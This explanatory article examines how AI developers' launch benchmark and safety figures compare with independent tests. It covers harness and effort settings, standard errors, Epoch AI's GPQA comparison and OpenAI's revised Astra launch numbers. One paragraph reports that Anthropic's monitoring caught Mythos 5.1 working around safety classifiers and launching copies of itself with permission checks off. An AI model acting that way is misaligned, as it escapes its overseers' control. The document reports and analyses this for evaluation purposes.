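# Checking AI developers' reported capability and safety results against independent tests

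## What developers report at launch and who checks it

Companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, publish test results for each new model when they release it. Some tests measure capability, such as how often the model fixes a software bug or correctly answers a hard science question. Others measure safety, such as how often it helps with a harmful request or makes a false statement. The company usually chooses, runs and scores the tests itself, and a figure it publishes about its own model is called a *reported result*. In an *independent test*, an outside organization chooses, runs and scores the test. In a *review*, outsiders examine the developer's tests, data and reasoning but don't run new tests on the model. Customers, journalists and regulators rely on reported results, but independent testers often get different numbers.

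### What comes out on launch day

Developers usually launch a model with an announcement, a table of scores and a long technical document called a system card. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), leads with feats from prerelease testing: the model designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Some feats of this sort are easy to check, since a computer can verify a formalized proof, but they don't show how many similar tasks the model failed.

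Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, has a table comparing the new model with two older Anthropic models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on fourteen benchmarks. Fable 5.2 leads on almost all of them, though Gemini beats it on a test of business workflows (53.9% to 51.4%). Half of Gemini's cells are blank, as are three of Astra's.

Developers describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version is more than 200 pages long and covers two configurations of one model. Claude Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards and is available to anyone, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available to vetted organisations. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house.

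Developers also edit these documents after launch. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as intended. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of an earlier card, which had rated alignment risk "low" where the body of the card rated it "very low". It also corrected its description of one benchmark, which included a grading change it had not yet applied in the runs that produced its published scores. An outsider trying to reproduce those scores from the original text would have graded the answers by the wrong rule.

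### What a score consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. For example, a benchmark might consist of 200 bugs from real programs, where a fix counts if the repaired program passes hidden checks. A model that fixes 120 of the bugs would score 60%.

The test was run on one *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A developer saves many checkpoints and may have several under one product name. A checkpoint can't open a file or run a program on its own, so the tester wraps it in a *harness*, which consists of the prompts, the tools, any memory, and the loop that returns each tool's output to the model until it finishes. The tester also picks a *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much computation the model uses to reason before it answers. The 60% score is for this combination of checkpoint,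 harness and reasoning effort. If the harness ran the repaired program fifty times instead of ten, or the tester raised the effort from medium to maximum, the same checkpoint might fix 130 bugs.

Published tables mix these settings. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, Anthropic lists Fable 5.2 at 49.1% with "xhigh" effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1% with medium effort. It lists Astra and its own Opus 5.5 at the highest effort each model offers. The page labels these settings, but a reader can't tell how much of Fable's eight-point lead over Gemini would remain at equal effort.

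### Which benchmarks developers choose to publish

Developers choose which benchmarks to report as well as the test settings. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 model releases from 11 developers in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in only one release. The most common, AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics contest, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, and the tenth most common appeared in about a quarter.

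For most benchmarks in a launch table, no rival has reported a result to compare with the score. This is partly because the sample includes models that produce images, audio or video, and nobody would expect a speech model and a coding model to share a test. Differences in model type do not so easily explain other findings. Thirty-six of the benchmarks were created wholly or partly by the same developer that then used them to score its own model. Developers also disagreed about what a given benchmark measures. Only 53.7% of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench, a programming test, presented it as a test of coding, while others filed it under reasoning or agent skills.

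Criticism also did little to reduce a benchmark's popularity. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the benchmark's appearances in the sample came after that report. Of the fifteen most popular benchmarks of 2025, only Humanity's Last Exam is still in the Fable 5.2 table, so a score from last year's launch often has no newer score to compare it with.

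Baack and colleagues found that none of the benchmarks in the announcements tested for bias, harm or security. They had deliberately left out system cards, where developers put such results. People who read just the announcements see only the capability results.

### Four kinds of claim

The statements in these documents differ a good deal in what it would take to check them.

The 49.1% on FrontierCode is an *absolute score*. To confirm it, an outsider needs the same tasks, scoring rule, checkpoint and effort setting, an equivalent harness, and enough tasks or repeat runs to tell a discrepancy from chance. Vals AI, one of the testing companies described below, attaches a margin to most of its figures for this reason. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists the model's score on an immigration benchmark as 75.44%, plus or minus 1.40 points.

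A *comparison with rivals* needs all of that for each model, under one setup, and developers often don't provide it. Anthropic generally takes other companies' figures from their own publications or from public leaderboards, and reruns the rival model only in some cases. The weakest comparison in the Fable 5.2 table is probably the one on CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, where Mythos 5.2 has 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has 61%. According to a footnote, each lab's scores come from unique tasks, so the two models were tested on different ones.

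Developers also report *measured safety rates*. Anthropic reports, for instance, that its monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 doing things such as working around safety classifiers, or launching copies of itself with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Outsiders can't rerun this measurement as they might a benchmark, because the traffic is private. To judge the figure, they would need to know what the monitored work consisted of, what counted as a case, and above all how many cases the monitor misses, since a monitor that misses half of them produces half the true rate. A refusal rate is easier to check, because anyone can write harmful requests and send them to the model, but the result depends on where the tester sends them. Mythos 5.1 handled such requests better on Anthropic's own website, where the company adds safety instructions to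 every conversation.

The hardest claim to check is that a model is below a danger threshold. Developers define these thresholds in words. OpenAI counts a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. A demonstration can show that a model has crossed a threshold. The evidence that a model is below one is its failure in tests, and it may have failed because the testers gave it a poor harness or too little effort, or because its safeguards got in the way. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon but could not replace the rare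 experts needed for a new one, and said it held this view "with some uncertainty".

To support such a judgement, a developer would need to show that it tried hard to draw out the capability in a version of the model without safeguards, and explain why the test results bear on the threshold. The explanation leaves room for discretion. On a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its danger thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are sensible, but an outsider could not have predicted that conclusion from the score.

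### Who does the checking

Most independent testers start by using a model through its API, the interface through which outside software sends it requests, just as paying customers do. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, recounted that most evaluators accessed Claude Fable 5, the model two versions before Fable 5.2, this way. Such testers get the model with its safeguards on, cannot see its weights, and have to wait for its release unless the developer gives them early access.

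- **Epoch AI** is a research group that tracks AI progress and runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. It normally tests models through the API. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it, according to the software company Vellum.
- **Artificial Analysis** combines many benchmarks into one "Intelligence Index". It uses the API, sometimes ahead of launch: Artificial Analysis (2026) evaluated Fable 5.1 for Anthropic before release and gave it 66.
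- **Vals AI** scores models on professional work such as law and finance, also through the API.
- **ARC Prize** is a nonprofit that sets abstract puzzles, keeps some of them unpublished and runs models on those itself. Developers can arrange for it to test a model before launch.
- **METR** is a nonprofit that studies how much models can do on their own, especially in AI research.
- **The UK AI Security Institute** and **the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation** are government bodies that concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They rely largely on voluntary agreements with developers. The US body's predecessor signed such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, for access to new models before and after release.

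The last three can examine a model more closely than an API customer can. For its assessment of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) had API access before release, a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in and an interview with a researcher there. It concluded, based partly on what Anthropic had told it, that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be verified. The work was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the text, which bears on how independent the assessment was. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promised tests by government agencies and selected safety organisations. Anthropic says external evaluators may receive versions of its models without the training against harmful behaviour. Threshold judgements require this kind of access, since someone who tests only the safeguarded model can't tell what it would do without the safeguards.

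Independent tests rarely reproduce a developer's number, because the tester usually measures something else. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page lists an index score of 65, which neither confirms nor contradicts any row of Anthropic's table. Even comparing that score to Fable 5.1's 66 is unreliable, because Fable 5.2 ranks first of 74 models despite its lower score, which suggests that Artificial Analysis changed the index between the two scores.

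### How often release reports include outside checks

In *The novelty exposed* (2026), Bahaeddin Türkoğlu of Ankara University counted such checks for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The study used a random sample of 40 technical reports, stratified by year from 2020 to 2026, out of 64 eligible ones linked from a widely used software library. Two language models from different companies read each sampled report and answered the same questions about it, giving a quotation and page number for each answer. A script confirmed that the quotations existed, and a third model settled disagreements.

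Eight of the 40 reports included a third-party evaluation. In eight, the developers reran the rival models under a single setup. Only the Mistral 7B report is in both groups. In 22 reports, some or all of the comparison scores came from other reports, so readers cannot tell whether a gap comes from the models or from how each team tested them.

The counts are uncertain because no human has yet checked the models' reading. On these three questions the two readers agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.73 and 0.77. The "any evaluation" standard is also easy to meet. Mistral 7B met it with a mention of an independent human evaluation. Türkoğlu could sample only models whose documentation links to a paper, so the most poorly documented ones are missing, and their record is unlikely to be better.

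The study doesn't cover closed models such as Claude or GPT, whose developers publish system cards and in some cases bring in METR or a government institute. It also records only what the report contained at release. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it the day after release without permission, whereas the developer of a closed model decides who gets access and on what terms.

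## When a difference between two scores is a real gap

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 answered 85.7% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Epoch AI gave the model the same test and got 84.5%. The 1.2-point difference might be due to chance, since a model can answer a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. The two organisations might also have run the test differently, or OpenAI might have picked a flattering result. It makes sense to check for chance first, because a gap that chance could easily produce isn't good evidence of anything else.

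### Repeating and replicating a test

Outsiders can check a score in two ways. They can *repeat* the test by running the same checkpoint on the same questions with the same prompt, harness, settings and scoring rule. Or they can *replicate* it by using their own setup to measure the same thing about the model, such as how well it handles graduate-level science.

If a repeat gives a clearly different number, something has gone wrong. The developer may have left a detail out of its description, one side may have made a mistake, or the model that outsiders can use may not be the one the developer tested. A mismatch in a replication is harder to interpret, because the difference between the two setups may explain it without anyone having made an error. It still means the score depends on the setup, so a customer with another setup shouldn't count on getting the same score.

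*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators using different harnesses gave the model LLaMA 65B scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. MMLU has thousands of questions, so chance would move the score by less than a point. The paper's public database keeps both scores as valid records.

Most outside checks are replications, because developers rarely publish enough detail for anyone to repeat their tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 101,955 published results, which included scores from both the developer and an outsider for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. The developers' entries never gave the basic settings needed for a rerun, such as the temperature (which controls how random the model's answers are) and the maximum length of an answer. Outsiders' entries gave them 16.6%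 of the time. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations in the collection.

### How much a score varies by chance

A benchmark score is an average over a limited number of questions, so luck affects it. The *standard error* is the typical size of that luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from Anthropic, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that the test's makers could have asked. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error is

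√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. For a model that gets 85% of them right in one run, p × (1 − p) is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Dividing by 198 gives 0.00064, and the square root of that is 0.025, or about 2.5 percentage points.

By convention, researchers call a gap *significant* if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. With this many questions, that means a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors. The gap between this run's score and a fixed value, such as a pass mark of 80%, must therefore exceed about 5 points to be significant. The threshold is higher when both scores are noisy and their errors are independent. The combined standard error is then √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points, so the gap must exceed about 7 points.

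These thresholds are too low when questions come in related groups. The reading test DROP, for example, asks many questions about each passage, so a model that misreads a passage is likely to get several wrong. For an Anthropic model on DROP, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the groups, compared with 0.44 from the simple calculation. Published margins may be too narrow for other reasons too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Solomon Messing, 2026) found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small. If so, a published standard error of 2 points should be between 3.3 and 5.

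Some comparisons ignore the standard error. Reuel and colleagues flagged scores for the same model that differed by more than 5%. They found such differences in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, but in only 7.2% of all the combinations that more than one party had reported. Because they used the same threshold for every benchmark, whatever its length, some of the flagged gaps may be due to chance on short tests. The threshold would also miss a 3-point gap on a test with 10,000 questions, though a gap that size would almost never arise by chance.

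### Two runs on the same questions

The 7-point threshold works for two exams with different questions. But a developer and an outside tester who both use GPQA Diamond ask the same 198 questions, so their scores aren't independent. If those questions happen to suit the model, both scores go up.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of luck. *Data noise* comes from which questions are on the test, and *prediction noise* comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. When the same setup is run twice on the same questions, only prediction noise can make the scores differ. Suppose a model always solves 148 of the 198 questions, never solves 10, and gets each of the other 40 right half the time. It averages 168 out of 198, or 85%. The 40 uncertain questions typically move its score by about 1.6 points from run to run, well below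 the 2.5 points calculated above. The difference between two single runs would need to be about 4.4 points to be significant. If a tester averaged 16 runs, the prediction noise in the average would fall to 0.4 points, while the data noise would stay the same.

Real models' scores on GPQA Diamond vary noticeably. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* describes running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on the benchmark with various prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and Epoch saw about as much variation when it kept the implementation fixed. Testers usually run such benchmarks 8 to 32 times and average the results.

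Whether data noise matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, proposes a way to separate two kinds of accuracy. As ExecutiveGov summarized it, *benchmark accuracy* concerns a fixed set of questions and *generalized accuracy* concerns the wider population of similar questions. If a developer reports 85% on GPQA Diamond, the claim is about the fixed set, so an outsider checking the number can ignore data noise. But if the developer says its model is better at science than a rival's, the claim is about the wider population, and the developer has to account for data noise.

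Comparing two models question by question removes much of the noise. Suppose model A answers 170 of the 198 questions correctly and model B answers 160. If A solved ten questions that B missed, and B solved none that A missed, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about once in 500 times. If A solved 30 that B missed, and B solved 20 that A missed, the totals would be the same, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five.

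Wang calculated how far apart two models' scores must be to differ significantly on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, when the models solve about half of them. The gap must be about 11 points if the analyst compares only totals from single runs, 8 points with a problem-by-problem comparison, and between 2 and 4 points if the analyst also averages many runs.

Comparing two models question by question requires each model's result on every question, but launch tables give only totals. Developers often copy a rival's score from the rival's own report, Türkoğlu found, and they then usually lack the rival's result on each question. Independent testers could supply this data. Epoch AI, for example, publishes logs of its GPQA Diamond runs that include every answer and how it was scored.

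### Epoch AI's comparison of eight models

Epoch used its own runs to check whether developers exaggerate their scores on GPQA Diamond. For each of eight developers, it took the best-performing model it had tested and compared its own result with the published one. Most of the published scores came from release papers, blog posts or model documentation. Mistral had not reported a score for its model, so Epoch used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed.

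| Model | Reported score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
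| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

For each model, Epoch divided the difference between the two scores by its standard error. For GPT-5, 1.2 points divided by 2.2 gives 0.55, far below the 1.96 needed for significance. The p-value is 0.59, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 59% of the time. None of the eight differences was significant. Epoch concluded that the reported scores were mostly close to its own and that systematic overestimation is probably rare.

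### What that comparison could have missed

A comparison that finds no significant gap may be too imprecise to detect one. If the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points, a developer that inflated its score by 3 points would show a significant gap only about 22% of the time. The inflation would have to be about 7 points to be detected 80% of the time. Miller calculated that, for two models compared on a 198-question test, the smallest difference detectable 80% of the time was 13.2 points if each model answered every question once and 7.5 points if each answered ten times.

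Epoch's standard errors also look too large for comparing two scores on the same questions. Epoch runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, which should bring prediction noise below one point, yet its standard errors range from 2 to 3.2 points. Most of that must be data noise, which doesn't cause differences between two such scores. A stricter test would leave out data noise, but it would require knowing how many runs went into each developer's figure. Meta's reported score for Llama 4 Maverick is 2.8 points above Epoch's. That gap would be unremarkable if Meta ran the test once, but if Meta averaged 16 runs, the cause would probably be the setup or the reporting rather than chance.

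Six of the eight reported scores were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all eight was 0.7 points. This is weak evidence of a small upward bias, since a fair coin lands heads at least six times in eight tosses about 14% of the time. The pattern is a little stronger without Mistral, whose score didn't come from the developer. Six of the remaining seven scores were higher, and the average difference across the seven was 1.1 points. A fair coin lands heads at least six times in seven tosses about 6% of the time. I would not rule out inflation of a point or two, but inflation of 7 points or more by several of these developers looks unlikely.

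The comparison also covered only one model per developer. Anthropic's was Claude Opus 4.1, but an earlier Anthropic model had shown a much larger gap on the same benchmark. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. That gap is significant by Epoch's method, with a p-value of about 0.001. Epoch attributed it to differences in settings but couldn't identify them, because evaluators often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

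Epoch treated its own scores as the truth and acknowledged that its comparison would miss any systematic error in its methods. If its setup had lowered every model's score by 2 points, for instance, an honest developer would have appeared to exaggerate by 2 points. Rerunning public questions also can't show whether a model saw them in training, since having seen them would raise both the original score and the rerun score.

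GPQA Diamond has become less useful for such checks as models have improved. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page lists GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, so a developer could overstate that model's score by at most 3.7 points. The same model at a higher effort setting is second with 96.1%. The difference is less than one question, so it doesn't show which setting is better.

### A larger comparison from 2026

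*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project by Sam Donahue at the AI safety research fellowship SPAR, compares reported and independent scores for 194 model-benchmark pairs across 15 benchmarks. The reported scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large across so many pairs, even though pairs that share a model or a benchmark aren't fully independent. Averaging over many pairs can also reveal a bias too small to be significant in any single pair.

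The project found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers, but it gives the p-value as 0.29 on its home page and 0.13 in *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026).

The 5-point average doesn't necessarily measure exaggeration. In SPAR's *How We Built This*, Donahue explains that the independent scores came from Artificial Analysis and Epoch, and that a language model matched the names of models and benchmarks across sources. The project then checked whether the two tests in each pair had used the same prompts, scoring and tools. Where the sources didn't give those details, the language model judged whether the setups matched. Developers rarely publish their settings, so it must often have had little evidence for that judgment.

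Donahue's own audit found 27 problems with the method, including bias in how it selected reasoning model variants and an arbitrary rule for setting aside outliers. The choice of variant could matter a lot, because a developer may report a model's score at high reasoning effort while the matched independent score comes from a lower setting.

The project's example of a matched pair is the model MiMo-V2-Flash, with a reported score of 83.7% on GPQA Diamond and an independent score of 83.5%. This 0.2-point gap is one twenty-fifth of the average gap, although the methodology page calls it typical of the average. It is close to what Epoch found on the same benchmark. GPQA Diamond is simple to run, with a fixed list of questions and four possible answers to each, so two testers' results have few ways to differ. They have many more in tests where a model uses tools and works through many steps.

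## How test settings change a score

Before running a benchmark, a tester has to choose a prompt, a reasoning effort, length and time limits, a number of attempts, a set of tools, a harness and a grading method. These choices usually move the score on a multiple-choice test by a few points, but some of them can move scores by tens of points on tasks where the model has to act over many steps.

### Prompt, effort and limits

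Epoch AI compared four public software packages for running GPQA Diamond. Two tell the model to think step by step, and the other two only specify how to give the final answer. The default temperature is 0 in one package, 0.5 in two and 1 in the fourth. These differences probably matter little for current models, since Epoch's scores varied about as much between repeat runs as between prompts.

In longer tasks a prompt can also describe what a good result looks like. According to a footnote in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, OpenAI ran the coding benchmark FrontierCode with a message telling Astra to avoid needless test files and unrelated clean-up, follow the project's conventions and aim for code that is ready to merge. The message resembles one in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and OpenAI says it did not optimize it for the test. On the main version of the benchmark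 Astra scored 53.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 53.5%, so an instruction that changed a score by half a point could change which model ranks first. The post doesn't give Astra's score without the message.

Reasoning effort can change a model's score substantially. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the model's scores at six effort settings on ARC-AGI-3, the organization's set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium, 54.8% at high and 62.7% at the maximum. With effort set to "none" it scored 35.2%, about twice its score at low effort. ARC Prize runs each configuration once, so luck may explain some of the unevenness.

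OpenAI's launch tables show each model's highest score at any effort setting. Reporting the highest score inflates results a little even when effort makes no difference, because it favors runs that scored high by chance. If six settings had the same true score and each run had a standard error of 2 points, the best of the six would be about 2.5 points too high on average.

Models write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a tester can cap the number of tokens in a response. A model that hits the cap before reaching its final answer usually gets no credit. Epoch found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA Diamond, but some companies that host the model allow fewer.

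Limits on steps can also change a score. OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench asks models to turn 20 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 5.5% when OpenAI stopped it after 300 turns and 11.5% with fewer limits. On another hacking test, ExploitGym, OpenAI lifted the six-hour time limit for its own two models, though it said they were fast enough for this to have little effect.

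### Several attempts and majority voting

A tester who collects several answers to each question has to decide how to combine them. Under *majority voting*, the most common answer counts as the model's answer. Suppose a model gets a certain question right 60% of the time, and the tester takes five independent samples. The majority is right if at least three of the five are right:

- three right: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346
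- four right: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259
- five right: 0.6⁵ = 0.078

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Taking its most common answer from five samples raises its accuracy to 68%. With 15 samples it would be 79%, and with 25 it would be 85%. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, voting over five samples lowers its accuracy to 32%. If the wrong answers differ from one another, two matching right answers can win the vote, so voting gives higher accuracy.

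A real benchmark contains both questions a model usually gets right and questions it usually gets wrong. In a hypothetical 100-question benchmark, the model has an 80% chance of answering each of 60 questions correctly on any one attempt, and a 30% chance for each of the other 40. The table shows how many questions it would solve on average under three scoring rules.

| Scoring rule | 60 easier questions | 40 harder questions | Score |
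|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 48.0 | 12.0 | 60% |
| Majority of five answers | 56.5 | 6.5 | 63% |
| At least one right answer in five | 60.0 | 33.3 | 93% |

The last rule works only if someone already knows the right answer or there is a quick way to check each attempt. It suits tasks such as getting a program to run, where failure is obvious. A patient who asks a model the same medical question five times can't tell which answer is right.

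OpenAI reported both single-attempt and four-attempt scores for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out a program's logic without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol's attempts had been independent, with a 55.9% chance of success on every task, it would have solved about 96% within four. Retries helped much less than that because Sol mostly failed the same tasks repeatedly.

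### Tools, harness and grader

ARC Prize does not let models run code or search the web by default, partly because a search could leak its unpublished puzzles. In one separate experiment, it let Astra run code with an outside harness called PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then programs for combat and for predicting the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. The people who set ARC Prize's human baseline did not have such tools, and ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

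On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Epoch found that switching the whole harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The interface between harness and model can also matter. On tau-bench, where the model deals with a simulated user, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between scores through its own API and through the generic one that many testers use.

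A score also depends on how the answers are graded. A script can check multiple-choice answers, and a coding benchmark can run the repaired program, but free-form answers often need a second model as judge. On HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, OpenAI scored the Claude models itself, using GPT-5.4 as the judge and adjusting for the length of each answer. For OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI used Claude scores obtained under the official rules, because Anthropic had changed some of the tasks and the grading for its own system card.

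The tester also has to decide how to handle technical failures. When Epoch compared companies that host open models, it counted a question as wrong if the connection still failed after three retries. For its public leaderboard, it normally reports a score only when no such errors remain. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of trouble with the test infrastructure.

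### The GPT-6 Astra launch

OpenAI published its Astra announcement shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026, withdrew it, and reposted it later that afternoon with different numbers. It first blamed the withdrawal on a software bug, then on an internet outage, and finally said that it could not disclose the reason but that the benchmark figures had nothing to do with it. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page. The last column below comes from a later version of OpenAI's post.

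| Reported result (%) | Sept. 3, 2:23 p.m. | Sept. 3, about 5:20 p.m. | Sept. 4 | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination test, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2 | 2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Hallucination test, GPT-5.6 Sol (lower is better) | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 78 | 83 | 87.8 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83 | 80.5 | 83 | 83 |
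| ExploitBench on recent flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 5.5 |

Other figures changed by less. Astra's coding score rose from 57.7% to 57.9%. On HealthBench Professional, the scores of two rival models also rose, from 56.6% to 58.1% for Fable 5.1 and from 54.5% to 56.4% for Claude Opus 5. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists listed 98.6% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, and the published post listed 99.9%. ARC Prize had measured 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI probably replaced the lower score with the higher one under its highest-score rule.

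OpenAI told Fortune that "most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points", depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the particular run. It said it had made fixes to make the numbers its best estimate of how the available model performs. That could account for the FrontierMath changes. Most of the FrontierMath scores match whole numbers of problems out of 41 (36 of 41 is 87.8%, and 32 of 41 is 78.0%), so Fable's ten-point drop may be a difference of four problems.

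Noise is a weaker explanation for the changes in hallucination rates, because both models' rates fell together and later returned to exactly their old values, as might happen if OpenAI had switched to a different version of the test and then switched back. Knowing the size of the test would help settle this. With 100 items, two independent runs could easily give 4.2% and 2% by chance, but with 2,000 items the gap would be about four standard errors.

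OpenAI had not published the number of items. Anka Reuel, who led the *Evaluation Cards* study, and Mike Hardy, also at Stanford, told Fortune that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation". They suspected "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning evaluations under different conditions to get the best score. They said a company can do this quickly and "it's better for their marketing". Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was less suspicious. He said the checkpoint, configuration, harness and grading are typically still changing in the last days before a launch, and that companies should state what changed whenever they revise a score.

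The later version of the post suggests that OpenAI was not looking for flattering numbers, because it went back to the higher hallucination rate for Astra and the higher FrontierMath score for Fable. But the flattering versions were online on launch evening, when many people first read the post. OpenAI's explanation of the ExploitBench figure also changed. It told Fortune that 11.5% reflected a reasoning level that customers could not buy, but in the later footnote it attributed the 5.5% to the 300-turn limit and noted that real customers would not face that limit. Astra scored 39.0% on the same test, which is about seven times 5.5% and a little over three times 11.5%.

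### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, the model sees a grid of colours and a set of legal moves but is not told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of moves the model makes on each level with the median for people who completed that level. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's semi-private games, which are unpublished but pass through the developers' APIs during testing.

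In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI blamed Sol's low score on the standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old messages, used *compaction*, in which the model summarizes a long conversation and continues from the summary. With these changes, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

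In September, ARC Prize tested Astra under the standard harness and under a second harness with OpenAI's two changes, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. Astra's best score under the standard harness was 62.7%, for $26,098 of computation. With the adapter, it scored 99.9% for $18,817, and at least 96.7% at every effort setting. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. The gap was wider for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% without it.

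OpenAI's launch table compares scores from two different harnesses, listing Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8% and Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. A footnote discloses that Astra used a different harness, but many reports left this out. The technology site TNW admitted to the same omission in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise.

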